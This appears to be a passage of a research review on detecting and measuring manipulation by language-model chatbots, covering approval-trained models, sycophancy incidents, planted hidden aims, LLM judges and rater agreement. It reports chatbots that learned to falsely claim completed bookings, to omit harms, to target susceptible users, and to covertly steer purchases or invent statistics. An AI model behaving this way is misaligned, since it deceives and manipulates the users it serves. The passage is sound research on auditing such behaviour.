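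### Training that rewards approval

When nobody has written an instruction, researchers can look for an aim in what the training rewarded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users disliked being told, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, much as message B leaves out the cheaper filter.

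The chatbot also learned to treat users differently. When only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement, it encouraged those users and behaved properly with the rest. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy often changed little after training. The model had behaved almost entirely acceptably before this training, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model for users' approval can lead it to manipulate them without being told to. However, the experiment involved no real users, and the researchers deliberately built situations in which manipulation would be rewarded.

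A milder case occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the problem. Automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update combined several changes, so OpenAI could not attribute the problem to the ratings alone.

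*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this could happen more generally. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the reward model may give higher scores to agreement, and the chatbot will then agree with false assumptions more often.

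This mechanism is plausible, but it may not cause most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on people's preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The models had already reached at least 92% of their later score after the previous stage, in which they learned from example answers.

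Yang and colleagues studied training on prepared pairs of better and worse answers, not repeated training on users' reactions, so their results don't contradict the experiment by Williams and colleagues. But they do weaken the case for assuming that a known incentive caused the behavior it would be expected to encourage. An auditor who finds that a developer rewarded approval and that the chatbot flatters people still needs to compare the chatbot with the model before that training to tell whether the training caused the flattery.

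### Written reasoning and internal states

If a model's written reasoning states a deceptive aim, the case is generally unambiguous, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept. But the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model has no such aim. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a search for selfish motives would have missed most of those replies.

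Researchers also try to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In May 2026, Anthropic described a method in which one copy of Claude translates activations into words and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from those words. Anthropic uses this indirect check because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the words directly. A good reconstruction suggests that the words carry information about the activations, but they could still mislead a human reader.

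To test a detector of hidden aims, researchers need examples in which they already know the aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Its statement was false within the scene, yet the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. A detector trained on examples like this might learn to recognise fiction rather than deception.

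### Planted aims as reference labels

Researchers can avoid guessing about a model's motives by giving it a hidden aim themselves. They then have a reliable reference label for whether the system was instructed to pursue that aim. This is an advantage over asking raters, who can't see the instructions, but the label doesn't show whether a particular message was manipulative.

Suppose an experimenter tells a shopping assistant to secretly promote the Brook in 100 conversations and gives it no such instruction in another 100. With the instruction, the assistant steers the customer in 60 conversations. In the other 40, the customer asks how often to change a cartridge or needs a feature that only the Brook has, and the assistant answers exactly as an honest one would. Without the instruction, the assistant imitates advertising copy in five conversations and tells parents that they are neglecting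 their children.

A perfect judge of manipulative messages would flag 65 conversations: the 60 with steering and the five with guilt appeals. Scored against the instruction, it would appear to have missed 40 cases and raised five false alarms, for an accuracy of 77.5%. Another judge could score higher by detecting something irrelevant, such as longer answers if the instructed assistant tends to write them.

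Checking whether the system acted on its aim narrows this gap. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, which researchers use to compare methods of uncovering them. Tools that read internal states sometimes helped, but an automated investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

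Shen and colleagues had people check a sample of the PUPPET conversations to confirm that the chatbot had pursued its assigned incentive. This check doesn't settle whether the conversations with a prosocial incentive count as manipulation. For example, a chatbot might give a lonely user supportive advice while secretly trying to improve their wellbeing. Under the definition that Smith and colleagues use for their warning interface, this could still be manipulation, even though the aim is kind. Someone who defines manipulation by harm would disagree, even after reading the chatbot's full instructions.

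### Searching for hidden intentions in general

An auditor of a real product usually doesn't know which aim to look for. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how much this matters in *Unknown Unknowns*. They induced one of ten "hidden intentions", including commercial, political and emotional manipulation, in some replies but not others, then gave LLM judges the prompts and replies. When the instructions described the relevant category, most judges labelled 84% to 89% of the replies correctly.

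Judges did much worse when asked only whether any manipulation was present. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the hidden intentions, while Claude Opus 4 missed almost none but wrongly flagged 66% of the clean replies. The newer GPT-5.4 missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10%. Giving GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once reduced the misses to 18% but raised the false alarms to 21%. Half of the test replies contained a hidden intention. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary use, so false alarms there could easily outnumber correct flags.

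Some of these errors may come from the labels. Each reply was labeled for only one category, so a judge could be marked wrong for correctly spotting a different kind of manipulation. The categories are also broad. One covers excessive caution and another covers insecure code, and either could result from poor training without any covert agenda. The high miss rates are harder to explain away, because the intentions behind the test replies were expressed openly and in a single turn.

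That openness also made the labels more trustworthy. Srivastav and colleagues labelled each reply by whether they had induced the intention, and human annotators who checked about 10% of the replies largely confirmed the labels. Message B would be harder to label because the intention doesn't appear in the reply. An auditor of a deployed product would also have no record of what someone induced and no clean version of the same reply for comparison.

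## Whether manipulative wording predicts influence

An auditor who cannot see a chatbot's instructions can usually still read its messages. If manipulative wording reliably predicted how far people change their minds, the auditor could estimate the chatbot's influence from transcripts, without recruiting thousands of volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative cues and outcomes with this possibility in mind. A strong association would have let developers estimate a model's influence before release by counting cues.

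### Manipulation detectors and real belief shifts

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the 1,035 PUPPET conversations. They took prompts from earlier systems for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion, and had GPT-4o score every conversation with each prompt. They then correlated each set of scores with how far the participant's belief had moved in either direction.

The prompt from MentalManip, the film-dialogue project, had a correlation of -0.022 with the size of the belief shift, where 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.039 for CLAIM, a system for analysing courtroom dialogue, 0.007 for a prompt for detecting lies, and -0.023 for PersuSafety's check for unethical strategies. Ratings of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness had correlations between -0.049 and 0.018. With this many conversations, chance can move a correlation by about 0.06 in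 either direction, so the results are compatible with no relationship and rule out anything more than a weak one.

The exception was another PersuSafety prompt, used to rate overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.137 with how far people moved, which is unlikely to be due to chance but is small in practice. The ratings account for roughly 2% of the variation between people in how far they moved. If both quantities follow a bell curve, guessing that whichever of two random participants had the higher-rated conversation moved further will be right about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. A developer comparing averages over thousands of conversations might get some use from such a score, but it is almost useless for judging a single conversation. It also doesn't measure manipulation specifically, since a chatbot with excellent arguments should get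 a high rating too.

This is good evidence against using these prompts to predict influence. It is weaker evidence that manipulative tactics don't work, partly because Shen and colleagues measured the size of each movement regardless of its direction. If a guilt appeal turns what would have been a 10-point move away from the chatbot's position into a 10-point move towards it, the appeal has made a 20-point difference, but the measured movement is 10 points either way.

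The detectors may also be poor at finding manipulation. While developing their warning interface, Smith and colleagues tried having a language model identify the chatbot's tactics and incentives from the conversation alone. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare its labels for 100 replies with those of two of the researchers. Kappa was between 0.010 and 0.106, and they abandoned the approach. Labels this inaccurate would correlate only weakly with belief shifts even if the tactics were highly effective.

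### Fear, guilt, blame and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues used a judge they had checked against human annotations. For the public policy conversations, they correlated the presence of each cue with later changes in the participant's beliefs and behaviour. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be followed by less change in both. Conversations in which the model maligned a group, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, tended to be followed by more belief change.

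Nobody assigned the cues at random, so these results don't establish that guilt trips backfire or that scapegoating works. The wording depended partly on the participant, and the model may have used fear and guilt when its other arguments were failing. Those appeals would then be most common in conversations with stubborn people, and would look ineffective even if they helped a little. Similarly, patients who receive the strongest drugs often do worse than others because they were sicker to begin with.

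The positive correlations could be misleading too. A participant who complains about the news media makes it easier for the model to cast more doubt on the media, and may already be close to agreeing with the model's position. The topic could also matter, since some policies offer an obvious group to blame, and people may also change their minds about those policies easily.

Another problem is the number of comparisons. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Four cues and four outcomes make 16 comparisons. If these were independent and no relationship were real, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one would pass this test. A stricter threshold would correct for this, but Akbulut and colleagues chose not to use one because they were exploring possible effects rather than confirming them.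 They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The pattern is therefore best treated as a set of ideas to test in further experiments.

A proper test would vary only the cue. For message A, researchers could show some customers the full text and others a version without the question about their children. If the full version sold more filters, the guilt appeal would be the likely reason.

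The closest test in the policy experiments compares the two versions of the model. The version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the version with only a covert goal. It strengthened the beliefs of 56% of the relevant participants, compared with 55% for the other version, and 14.7% of people donated after talking to it, compared with 14.6%. Its lead was larger in getting people to switch sides, but chance could easily explain that gap. The list of psychological tactics made similarly little difference in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

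These comparisons show that a model's cue rate can rise a lot without a detectable change in its influence. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between the two measures. The comparisons don't rule out that cues have an effect, because the figures for strengthened beliefs are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 6, and most replies from the manipulative version contained no cue.

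The effect of a message also depends on what its reader knows. The warnings that Smith and colleagues tested cut belief shifts by 78%, although the chatbot had the same tactics available for warned and unwarned readers. The two groups didn't read identical messages, since the chatbot adapted to their replies and was instructed to back off when they resisted. Even so, a score based only on the chatbot's wording would probably have missed most of the difference in belief shifts.

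### Asking a model to predict the shift

Language models do better when researchers ask them about influence instead of manipulation. Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation, the belief statement and the participant's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. With a correlation of 0.46, a model would correctly guess which of two random participants had the larger shift about 65 times in 100.

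The predictions were still far from accurate. Their typical error was 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale, using a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Predicting the group's average shift for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points. Without that extra weight, predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the distance that the average participant moved. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than the no-change prediction, at 15.9 and 16.6. These are older models, and newer ones might do better.

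These correlations also aren't directly comparable with those of the detectors. The predictors had to predict the direction of each person's shift as well as its size, and they were given the starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so even a formula based only on the starting rating could make some useful predictions. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation alone carries meaningful information about the shift. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with such a formula.

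Adding each participant's age, personality and values gave little consistent improvement. The kind of conversation seemed to matter more. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and used the participant's profile. When the chatbot had a prosocial incentive and used the profile, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that influence is easier to predict when the persuader's strategy is more obvious. If so, predictions would be least reliable for subtle steering like message B.

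### Recognising persuasion after it has happened

The most impressive result comes from Han, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ψ-Bench*, a benchmark for persuading people with different personalities. They checked their LLM judge using discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark the replies that changed their minds, so the record of successful persuasion comes from the people who were persuaded.

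The judge scored each discussion from 1 to 9 for its persuasive effect. It would score a randomly chosen successful case above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it was instructed to assess the effect from the poster's own responses. If the poster writes "I hadn't thought of it that way", the judge can score the discussion without evaluating the argument. This method is useful for sorting old conversations, but a developer can't use it to predict the effect of an unsent message.

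Han and colleagues also had the judge score the challenger's side of the discussion. Its ratings of argument quality identified the successful case about 77% of the time, and its ratings of how well the arguments suited the poster did so 75% of the time. These results suggest that the text contains some information about its likely effect. But the judge could still see the poster's responses, which may have influenced its ratings, and neither rating measures manipulation.

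In a further test, they deleted the poster's last response and had a model write a replacement based on a profile of the poster. The judge's success rate fell to 67% when it scored the discussion with the replacement. When the model wrote the replacement without the profile, the success rate was 61%.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used the same forum but removed the poster's reactions. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. They gave eight models the post and one reply at a time, and asked them to answer, as the poster, whether the reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

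Some of the errors may be due to the forum's records, since a poster can be persuaded without saying so. But the models' mistakes also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly erred by accepting failed replies when it played the poster, and by rejecting successful ones when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were less likely to judge a reply persuasive when they acted as observers, so an evaluator could change a message's predicted influence by rewording the question.

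The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave too much weight to appeals to expertise or personal experience. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters, but the models accepted them only 24% of the time on average. This finding is based on only about 60 replies, but if it holds up, LLM judges would tend to underestimate the influence of a guilt trip. Using several judges might not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

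The two studies used different models and selected different discussions, so the difference in their results has more than one cause. Still, the judge did best when it could read the poster's reaction, and the models in the study by Chen and colleagues did little better than chance without seeing it. Dementaviciute and colleagues describe a similar divide in earlier research. Automated tests that score arguments agree well with human judgements, but results are mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

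### Two readings of the weak correlations

Text scores have failed as a substitute for experiments. A regulator applying Article 5 of the AI Act has to show that a practice distorts people's decisions, and a high cue count is poor evidence of that. A low count is also poor evidence that a product is safe, because a chatbot can steer people with ordinary-sounding recommendations.

On the other reading, text scores measure process harm, which is a wrong whether or not the manipulation succeeds. Shen and colleagues take a similar view of the detectors they tested. They call them "linguistic classifiers" rather than "behavioral predictors", and they accept that spotting deceptive language is useful in its own right.

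The three test messages show how a perfectly accurate detector could fail to predict influence. Suppose most customers see through message A, message B sends many buyers to the Brook, and message C persuades nearly everyone to hang up on fraudsters. A detector with all the facts would flag A, the least influential message, and B, but not C, the most influential. Across many such messages, the correlation between manipulation and influence could easily be zero or negative without any fault in the detector, because honest messages can be very persuasive and manipulative ones can be clumsy.

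The second reading is a more convincing account of what a manipulation score should measure, but it has limits. Barnhill's definition excludes failed attempts, and even El-Sayed and colleagues require a manipulative output to be likely to influence people. If careful experiments showed that a cue never influenced anyone, it would be hard to justify keeping it on the list. An average effect of zero wouldn't show this, because a fear appeal might annoy most readers and still overwhelm a few anxious ones.

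A weak correlation with influence also does not show that a score measures manipulation, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Someone who defends a text score on the second reading therefore needs separate evidence that the messages it flags are manipulative.

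## Whether human judgements can serve as the standard

That evidence usually comes from human raters, whose answers serve as reference labels. These labels are useful only if raters agree about particular messages and know enough to judge them.

### Agreement beyond chance

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) had a small language model answer everyday questions, such as which supplements to take for insomnia. The model answered each question once normally and once with an instruction to manipulate the user, for example by hinting at expertise. The researchers produced a third answer by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest. For 130 of the questions, three online raters each picked the most and the least manipulative of the three answers. In 72% of these ratings, raters ranked the instructed answer as more manipulative than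 the normal one.

The 72% figure does not show a consensus, because raters could produce it without agreeing about any particular question. If two raters ignored the text and each picked the instructed answer at random 72% of the time, both would pick it with a probability of 0.72², or about 0.52, and both would pick the normal answer with a probability of 0.28², or about 0.08. They would therefore agree on about 60% of questions by chance, which is close to the 59% on which the real raters agreed.

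Kappa corrects for chance by expressing the agreement beyond it as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.59 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about −0.025. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups.

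Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With observed disagreement of 0.41 and expected disagreement of 0.40, alpha is also about −0.025. Eshuijs and colleagues chose alpha because each rater saw only some of the questions, and alpha can handle missing ratings. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

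Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Three raters who each pick the instructed answer at random 72% of the time will produce a majority for it on about 81% of questions (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). A researcher could truthfully report that most raters found the instructed answer more manipulative on four questions out of five, even though the raters did not tend to single out the same questions. Eshuijs and colleagues simulated independent raters like these and reproduced the majority rate they had observed.

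The 72% is above the 50% expected from raters with no preference, so the instructions evidently made the model's answers more manipulative on average. But researchers need labels for individual messages to check an LLM judge, and these ratings provide few reliable ones.

Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappa values largely to the lopsided split between the two options, but a 72% split still leaves considerable room for agreement above chance. The raters' agreement could have exceeded chance by up to 40 percentage points, yet it did not exceed chance at all. A more extreme split can lower kappa much further. If two raters each call 95% of messages manipulative, they will agree on about 90% by chance, so even 93% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.26. There is some evidence of agreement on individual questions, because the raters' majority matched an LLM judge's preference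 on 84% of questions, excluding ties, compared with the 77% expected by chance.

The result also depends on what counts as an item. If each answer is an item, and raters label it as more or less manipulative than its partner, half of the labels are of each kind. Chance agreement then falls to 50%, and the same ratings give a kappa of (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.18. This kappa is higher because it counts the raters' agreement that instructed answers tend to be more manipulative as agreement beyond chance. This probably explains why Eshuijs and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.20 for the ranking of all three answers.

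### How far trained raters agree

Raters in the main manipulation datasets did better, as the table shows.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Three online workers per question | Ranking of three answers by manipulativeness | Alpha 0.20 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Five students | Manipulation in group conversations from *Survivor* | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
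| Gao and colleagues | Three students per dialogue, from a pool of 12 | Whether a dialogue from a web video is manipulative | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three students per dialogue, from a pool of 17 | Whether a film dialogue is manipulative | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained raters | Which tactic a chatbot used, in 98 turns | Alpha 0.47 |
| Shen and colleagues | The same two raters | How manipulative a chatbot was, from 1 to 5, in 17 conversations | Alpha 0.61 |
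| Shen and colleagues | The same two raters | How far it pursued a hidden incentive, from 1 to 5, in 17 conversations | Alpha 0.80 |

By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate. Raw agreement is easier to understand. MentalManip's annotators were unanimous on 73% of its film dialogues. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so two annotators agreed on about 82% of the dialogues on average. The same calculation gives 78% for the web-video dialogues, where the annotators were unanimous on 3,355 of 5,000.

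Better preparation did not bring near-perfect agreement. Khanna and colleagues gave their annotators training sessions, worked examples and a manual of definitions, but the annotators still found accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard to label. They had less trouble with anger and shaming. Gao and colleagues trained their candidates and accepted only those who scored at least 85% on a test of 100 MentalManip dialogues that earlier annotators had labelled unanimously. This test favours people who judge clear cases much as those annotators did, so a random group of readers might agree less.

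Raters can also agree that a dialogue is manipulative without agreeing on the technique used. In MentalManip, a majority of annotators found manipulation in 2,818 dialogues. In 664 of these, almost a quarter, no two of the three annotators chose the same technique.

The two raters who checked 17 PUPPET conversations gave the same manipulation score to only 6 of them. Their alpha was still 0.61, presumably because most of their differences were small. They agreed more closely on how far the chatbot had pursued its hidden incentive, which is closer to a factual question. However, 17 conversations are too few for a precise comparison.

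Shen and colleagues also compared an LLM judge's ratings with the human ones and found a correlation of 0.57. A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are at the same level. When the chatbot had a hidden incentive, human raters scored its pursuit of that incentive at 4.54 out of 5 on average, while the judge scored it at 2.17. When it had none, the averages were 1.42 and 1.17. The judge ranked the conditions in the right order, but anyone relying on its 2.17 alone would have concluded that the chatbot had made little attempt to steer people.

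### Google DeepMind's check on its judge

Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear cases. For each of the eight cues, they assembled replies that plainly did or did not contain it, and had them labelled by between two and five outside experts, who were university professors studying manipulation, deception, persuasion or influence. The judge labelled about 95% of the replies correctly (accuracy 0.948). About 93% of the replies it flagged contained the cue (precision 0.928), and it flagged about 94% of the replies that contained the cue (recall 0.938).

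They then built a harder "challenge set" from up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The set contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. An updated judge labelled the replies again, and two people labelled each one using written definitions and examples. Measured against the human labels, the updated judge's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision 0.699.

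If both figures describe all the replies pooled together, correct flags made up at most 57.3% of the replies. They were 69.9% of the judge's flags, so the judge flagged at most 82% of the replies, and at most 25% of all replies were false alarms. The judge and the people disagreed on about 43% of the replies, so in at least 18% the people saw a cue and the judge did not. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' description of the judge as conservative.

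Experts labelled a small number of replies from the challenge set. Agreement (alpha) was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues.

This conclusion is weakly supported. An alpha of 0.15 is lower than any value in the table above. With so few replies, the gap between the two alphas could be due to chance. The way the replies were chosen probably lowered both alphas, because it removed the harmless ones that everyone would have agreed on. The more important result may be that professors and laypeople agreed no more than they would by chance. If so, it is hard to tell how much of the judge's low accuracy on the challenge set came from its own mistakes and how much from the laypeople's labels.

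#### How choosing clear cases raises accuracy

Neither accuracy figure shows how the judge would perform in ordinary use, because each depends on which replies the researchers chose. If 80% of a test set were clear cases and 20% were challenging ones, overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.948 + 0.2 × 0.573, or about 87%. The same judge would score about 65% if the proportions were reversed, and a developer who tested only clear cases could report 95%.

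Keeping only the items that raters agree on has a similar effect. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, given a few examples, was right on 72.4% of the unanimous dialogues and 67.2% of the full set. Unanimous dialogues make up 73% of the full set, so its accuracy on the disputed ones was probably about 53%, little better than chance. This is only an estimate, because the two test samples were drawn separately. Some of the model's errors on disputed dialogues may also not be real errors, since the "correct" answer to each was decided by a two-to-one vote.

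Gao and colleagues tested their detector on their own dataset and on MentalManip, using only the dialogues on which annotators were unanimous. Eshuijs and colleagues left four of their 13 categories of manipulation, including false dichotomies, out of their main tests, partly because the model's normal answers often contained the same fault. In the remaining nine, a judge shown both a normal and a manipulative answer preferred the normal one 98.89% of the time. These are reasonable ways to get clean labels, but real messages include the cases that the researchers removed.

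Easy negatives can also make a poor judge look accurate. If 8.8% of replies contain a cue, as in the covert-goal condition of the policy experiments, a judge that never flags anything will be right 91.2% of the time. A high share of positives can have the same effect. About 70% of Gao and colleagues' unanimous dialogues were manipulative, so GPT-5 Chat's score of 70.9% is hardly better than it would have got by calling every dialogue manipulative.

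The challenge set is also limited to replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it can't show how often that version missed a cue. Any form of manipulation that the earlier version never flagged would be absent from the set.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. After long sessions, MentalManip's annotators reported fatigue, and some became so sensitive to possible cues that they saw manipulation too readily. Rest and shorter sessions should help. Adding raters also helps if their mistakes are independent. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%.

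Adding raters doesn't help when they all lack the same fact, such as the commission behind message B. Raters can also disagree because some know more than others, as may have happened when some MentalManip annotators recognised the films and knew more about the characters. Researchers can address both problems by giving every rater the relevant facts, but only if they know those facts themselves.

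Raters with the same facts can also set different thresholds. Two people may both notice the guilt appeal in message A, but one may call it manipulative and the other ordinary pushy advertising. Wang and colleagues report that some of their annotators set higher thresholds than others. Training with agreed examples can bring raters closer together, but the trainers have to choose where the line goes. If raters then agree, the training has worked, but the line may still be in the wrong place.

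Different definitions are easier to deal with, at least in principle. Wang et al. and Gao et al. both define mental manipulation as influence for the manipulator's benefit. A rater who follows this definition should not label Barnhill's flirting nurse as manipulative, because the flirting is for the patient's benefit. Clear instructions can settle which definition raters use, but the labels will then reflect that definition's faults, and more consistent raters will reproduce those faults more reliably.

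Disagreements between raters are hardest to remove when they come from differences in values. Two raters might agree that a charity's appeal uses vivid suffering to raise money, and that manipulation means taking unfair advantage of people's emotions, but disagree about whether this appeal is unfair. Someone who supports the cause may be more forgiving. More instructions would resolve the disagreement only by telling raters which moral view to adopt. Recruiting more people from different backgrounds wouldn't resolve it, but would show how common each view is.

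Confidence ratings suggest that raters who disagree with the majority aren't just guessing. Gao and colleagues asked the three annotators of each dialogue to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then calculated the majority's share of the total. That share is 1 when all three agree. It averaged 0.87, so if that average covers the same 5,000 dialogues, the share in disputed dialogues must have averaged about 0.60. It would have averaged 0.67 if lone dissenters had been as confident as the two people who outvoted them, so the dissenters were somewhat more confident on average. A confident rater can still be careless, but if most dissenters had been unsure and picked an answer at random, they would probably have reported lower confidence.

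### Influence that goes unnoticed

Some manipulation works only if people fail to notice it, so it becomes harder to label as it becomes stronger. Most labelling tasks become easier as the thing being labelled becomes stronger. For example, more readers will call a comment an insult the more insulting it is.

Suppose one chatbot steers 60 of its 100 customers to the option it promotes, and 10 of the 100 call it manipulative. A clumsier chatbot steers 10 of its 100 customers, but 70 call it manipulative. If customers' judgements are the standard, the clumsier chatbot is rated seven times as manipulative as the first. A developer who trained a model to avoid these complaints might teach it to be subtle instead of honest.

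In the bookshop experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Some other kinds of manipulation are easier to notice. People who are being guilt-tripped or persistently nagged often know exactly what is happening, and their reports are good evidence of it.

Outside raters have some advantages over the target. They have time to reread the conversation, they aren't making the decision themselves, and they are on guard because of the question they have been asked. But extra suspicion also produces false alarms, and it won't help them find a fact that is missing from the text. In one of Eshuijs and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success. The model, which had been instructed to make up statistics, cites a survey by a "Global Professional Development Institute" in which 92% of experts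 supposedly agreed that it was crucial. A reader who trusts the institute has no obvious reason to object.

Manipulation can be easier to spot when a judge has a more honest answer to compare with. The smallest judge that Eshuijs and colleagues tested rated this answer 2 out of 10 for manipulation when it saw the answer alone, and 7 when it also saw the more honest version. Across the nine retained categories, the larger GPT-4.1 judge scored the instructed answer above a normal one 89% of the time when it saw one answer at a time, and 95% when it also saw an honest alternative to each. But the smallest judge did worse overall when it was given the alternatives.

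The human raters in that study also saw the answers side by side, which chatbot users rarely do. An evaluator could give raters of message B a similar advantage by showing them a full comparison of the filters. The comparison would reveal the cheaper filter but not the commission. Raters could also read a hundred conversations from the same assistant. They might then notice that it recommends the Brook to nearly everyone, which they couldn't learn from a single message.

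To find out how much raters miss, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from raters. In an experiment, they can plant a hidden aim, confirm that it changed people's choices, and count how many people noticed it. Outside an experiment, a lack of complaints could mean that a chatbot is honest or that it conceals its aims well. The possibility of concealment doesn't justify calling a message manipulative, so anyone who claims that all the raters missed something still has to show what it was, for example by finding the commission agreement or showing that the recommendations change with the commission.

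### Targets, bystanders, experts and debriefed participants

Only the people who talked to the chatbot know what they expected from it, what they already believed, and whether they felt under pressure, and several definitions of manipulation depend on such facts. They are much less reliable judges of what the system was trying to do. Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had been, and explained that this meant having a hidden incentive that it was pushing them towards, but participants could only guess this from the conversation. Some people may also be reluctant to admit that a chatbot fooled them.

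Bystanders, such as online workers who read a transcript, have no pride at stake and are relatively cheap to recruit in large numbers. They are a sensible choice for studying how ordinary readers would react to the wording. They can't report what the target knew or felt, and without training, they may answer almost at random on borderline cases.

Experts should be better at applying a technical definition consistently, for example when distinguishing an exaggerated danger from a real one, but they may share theories that other people reject. Akbulut and colleagues consulted professors in relevant fields when choosing their eight cues, and professors with similar expertise labelled the clear cases. High accuracy on those cases shows that the judge can apply the cues much as these experts do. It is weaker evidence that these are the right cues, or that the public would agree with the experts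 about what counts as manipulation.

Participants who learn about the hidden aim afterwards have both the target's experience and the missing facts, so they are the best judges of whether they would have objected to the influence had they known. Shen and colleagues revealed the chatbot's incentive to their participants and then asked whether it was morally wrong, which was a different question from the one they had asked before the reveal. A lonely user might approve of an incentive to improve their wellbeing and still feel manipulated by the secrecy. Researchers could measure how much the hidden facts change people's judgements by asking for a manipulation rating both before and after the reveal.

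Debriefed participants are imperfect judges too. They may feel foolish or angry, and the researchers' description of the incentive may suggest the expected answer. They may also know about the incentive without knowing whether it affected their choice. Someone who bought the Brook can't know whether they would have bought it after an honest comparison. Debriefing is practical in an experiment, where the researchers know the aim, but an auditor of a commercial chatbot may not know of any aim to reveal.

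No single group can answer every question. The people a message targets can best describe their experience of it, and trained raters or experts can check the text for defined cues. The best human evidence about message B would be debriefed participants saying that the concealment mattered to them. If an evaluator can check the operator's records, none of these groups should have to guess whether the operator earns a commission.

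### Whether disagreement is error or information

Researchers usually combine the raters' answers into one label, as Wang and colleagues did in both versions of MentalManip. A single label is useful partly because a moderator must either block a message or let it through. Combining answers also means that other raters can outvote a mistake. A rater who overlooks the deadline in message A has made a mistake rather than taken a different view of manipulation, and keeping that answer as a legitimate perspective would make the labels worse.

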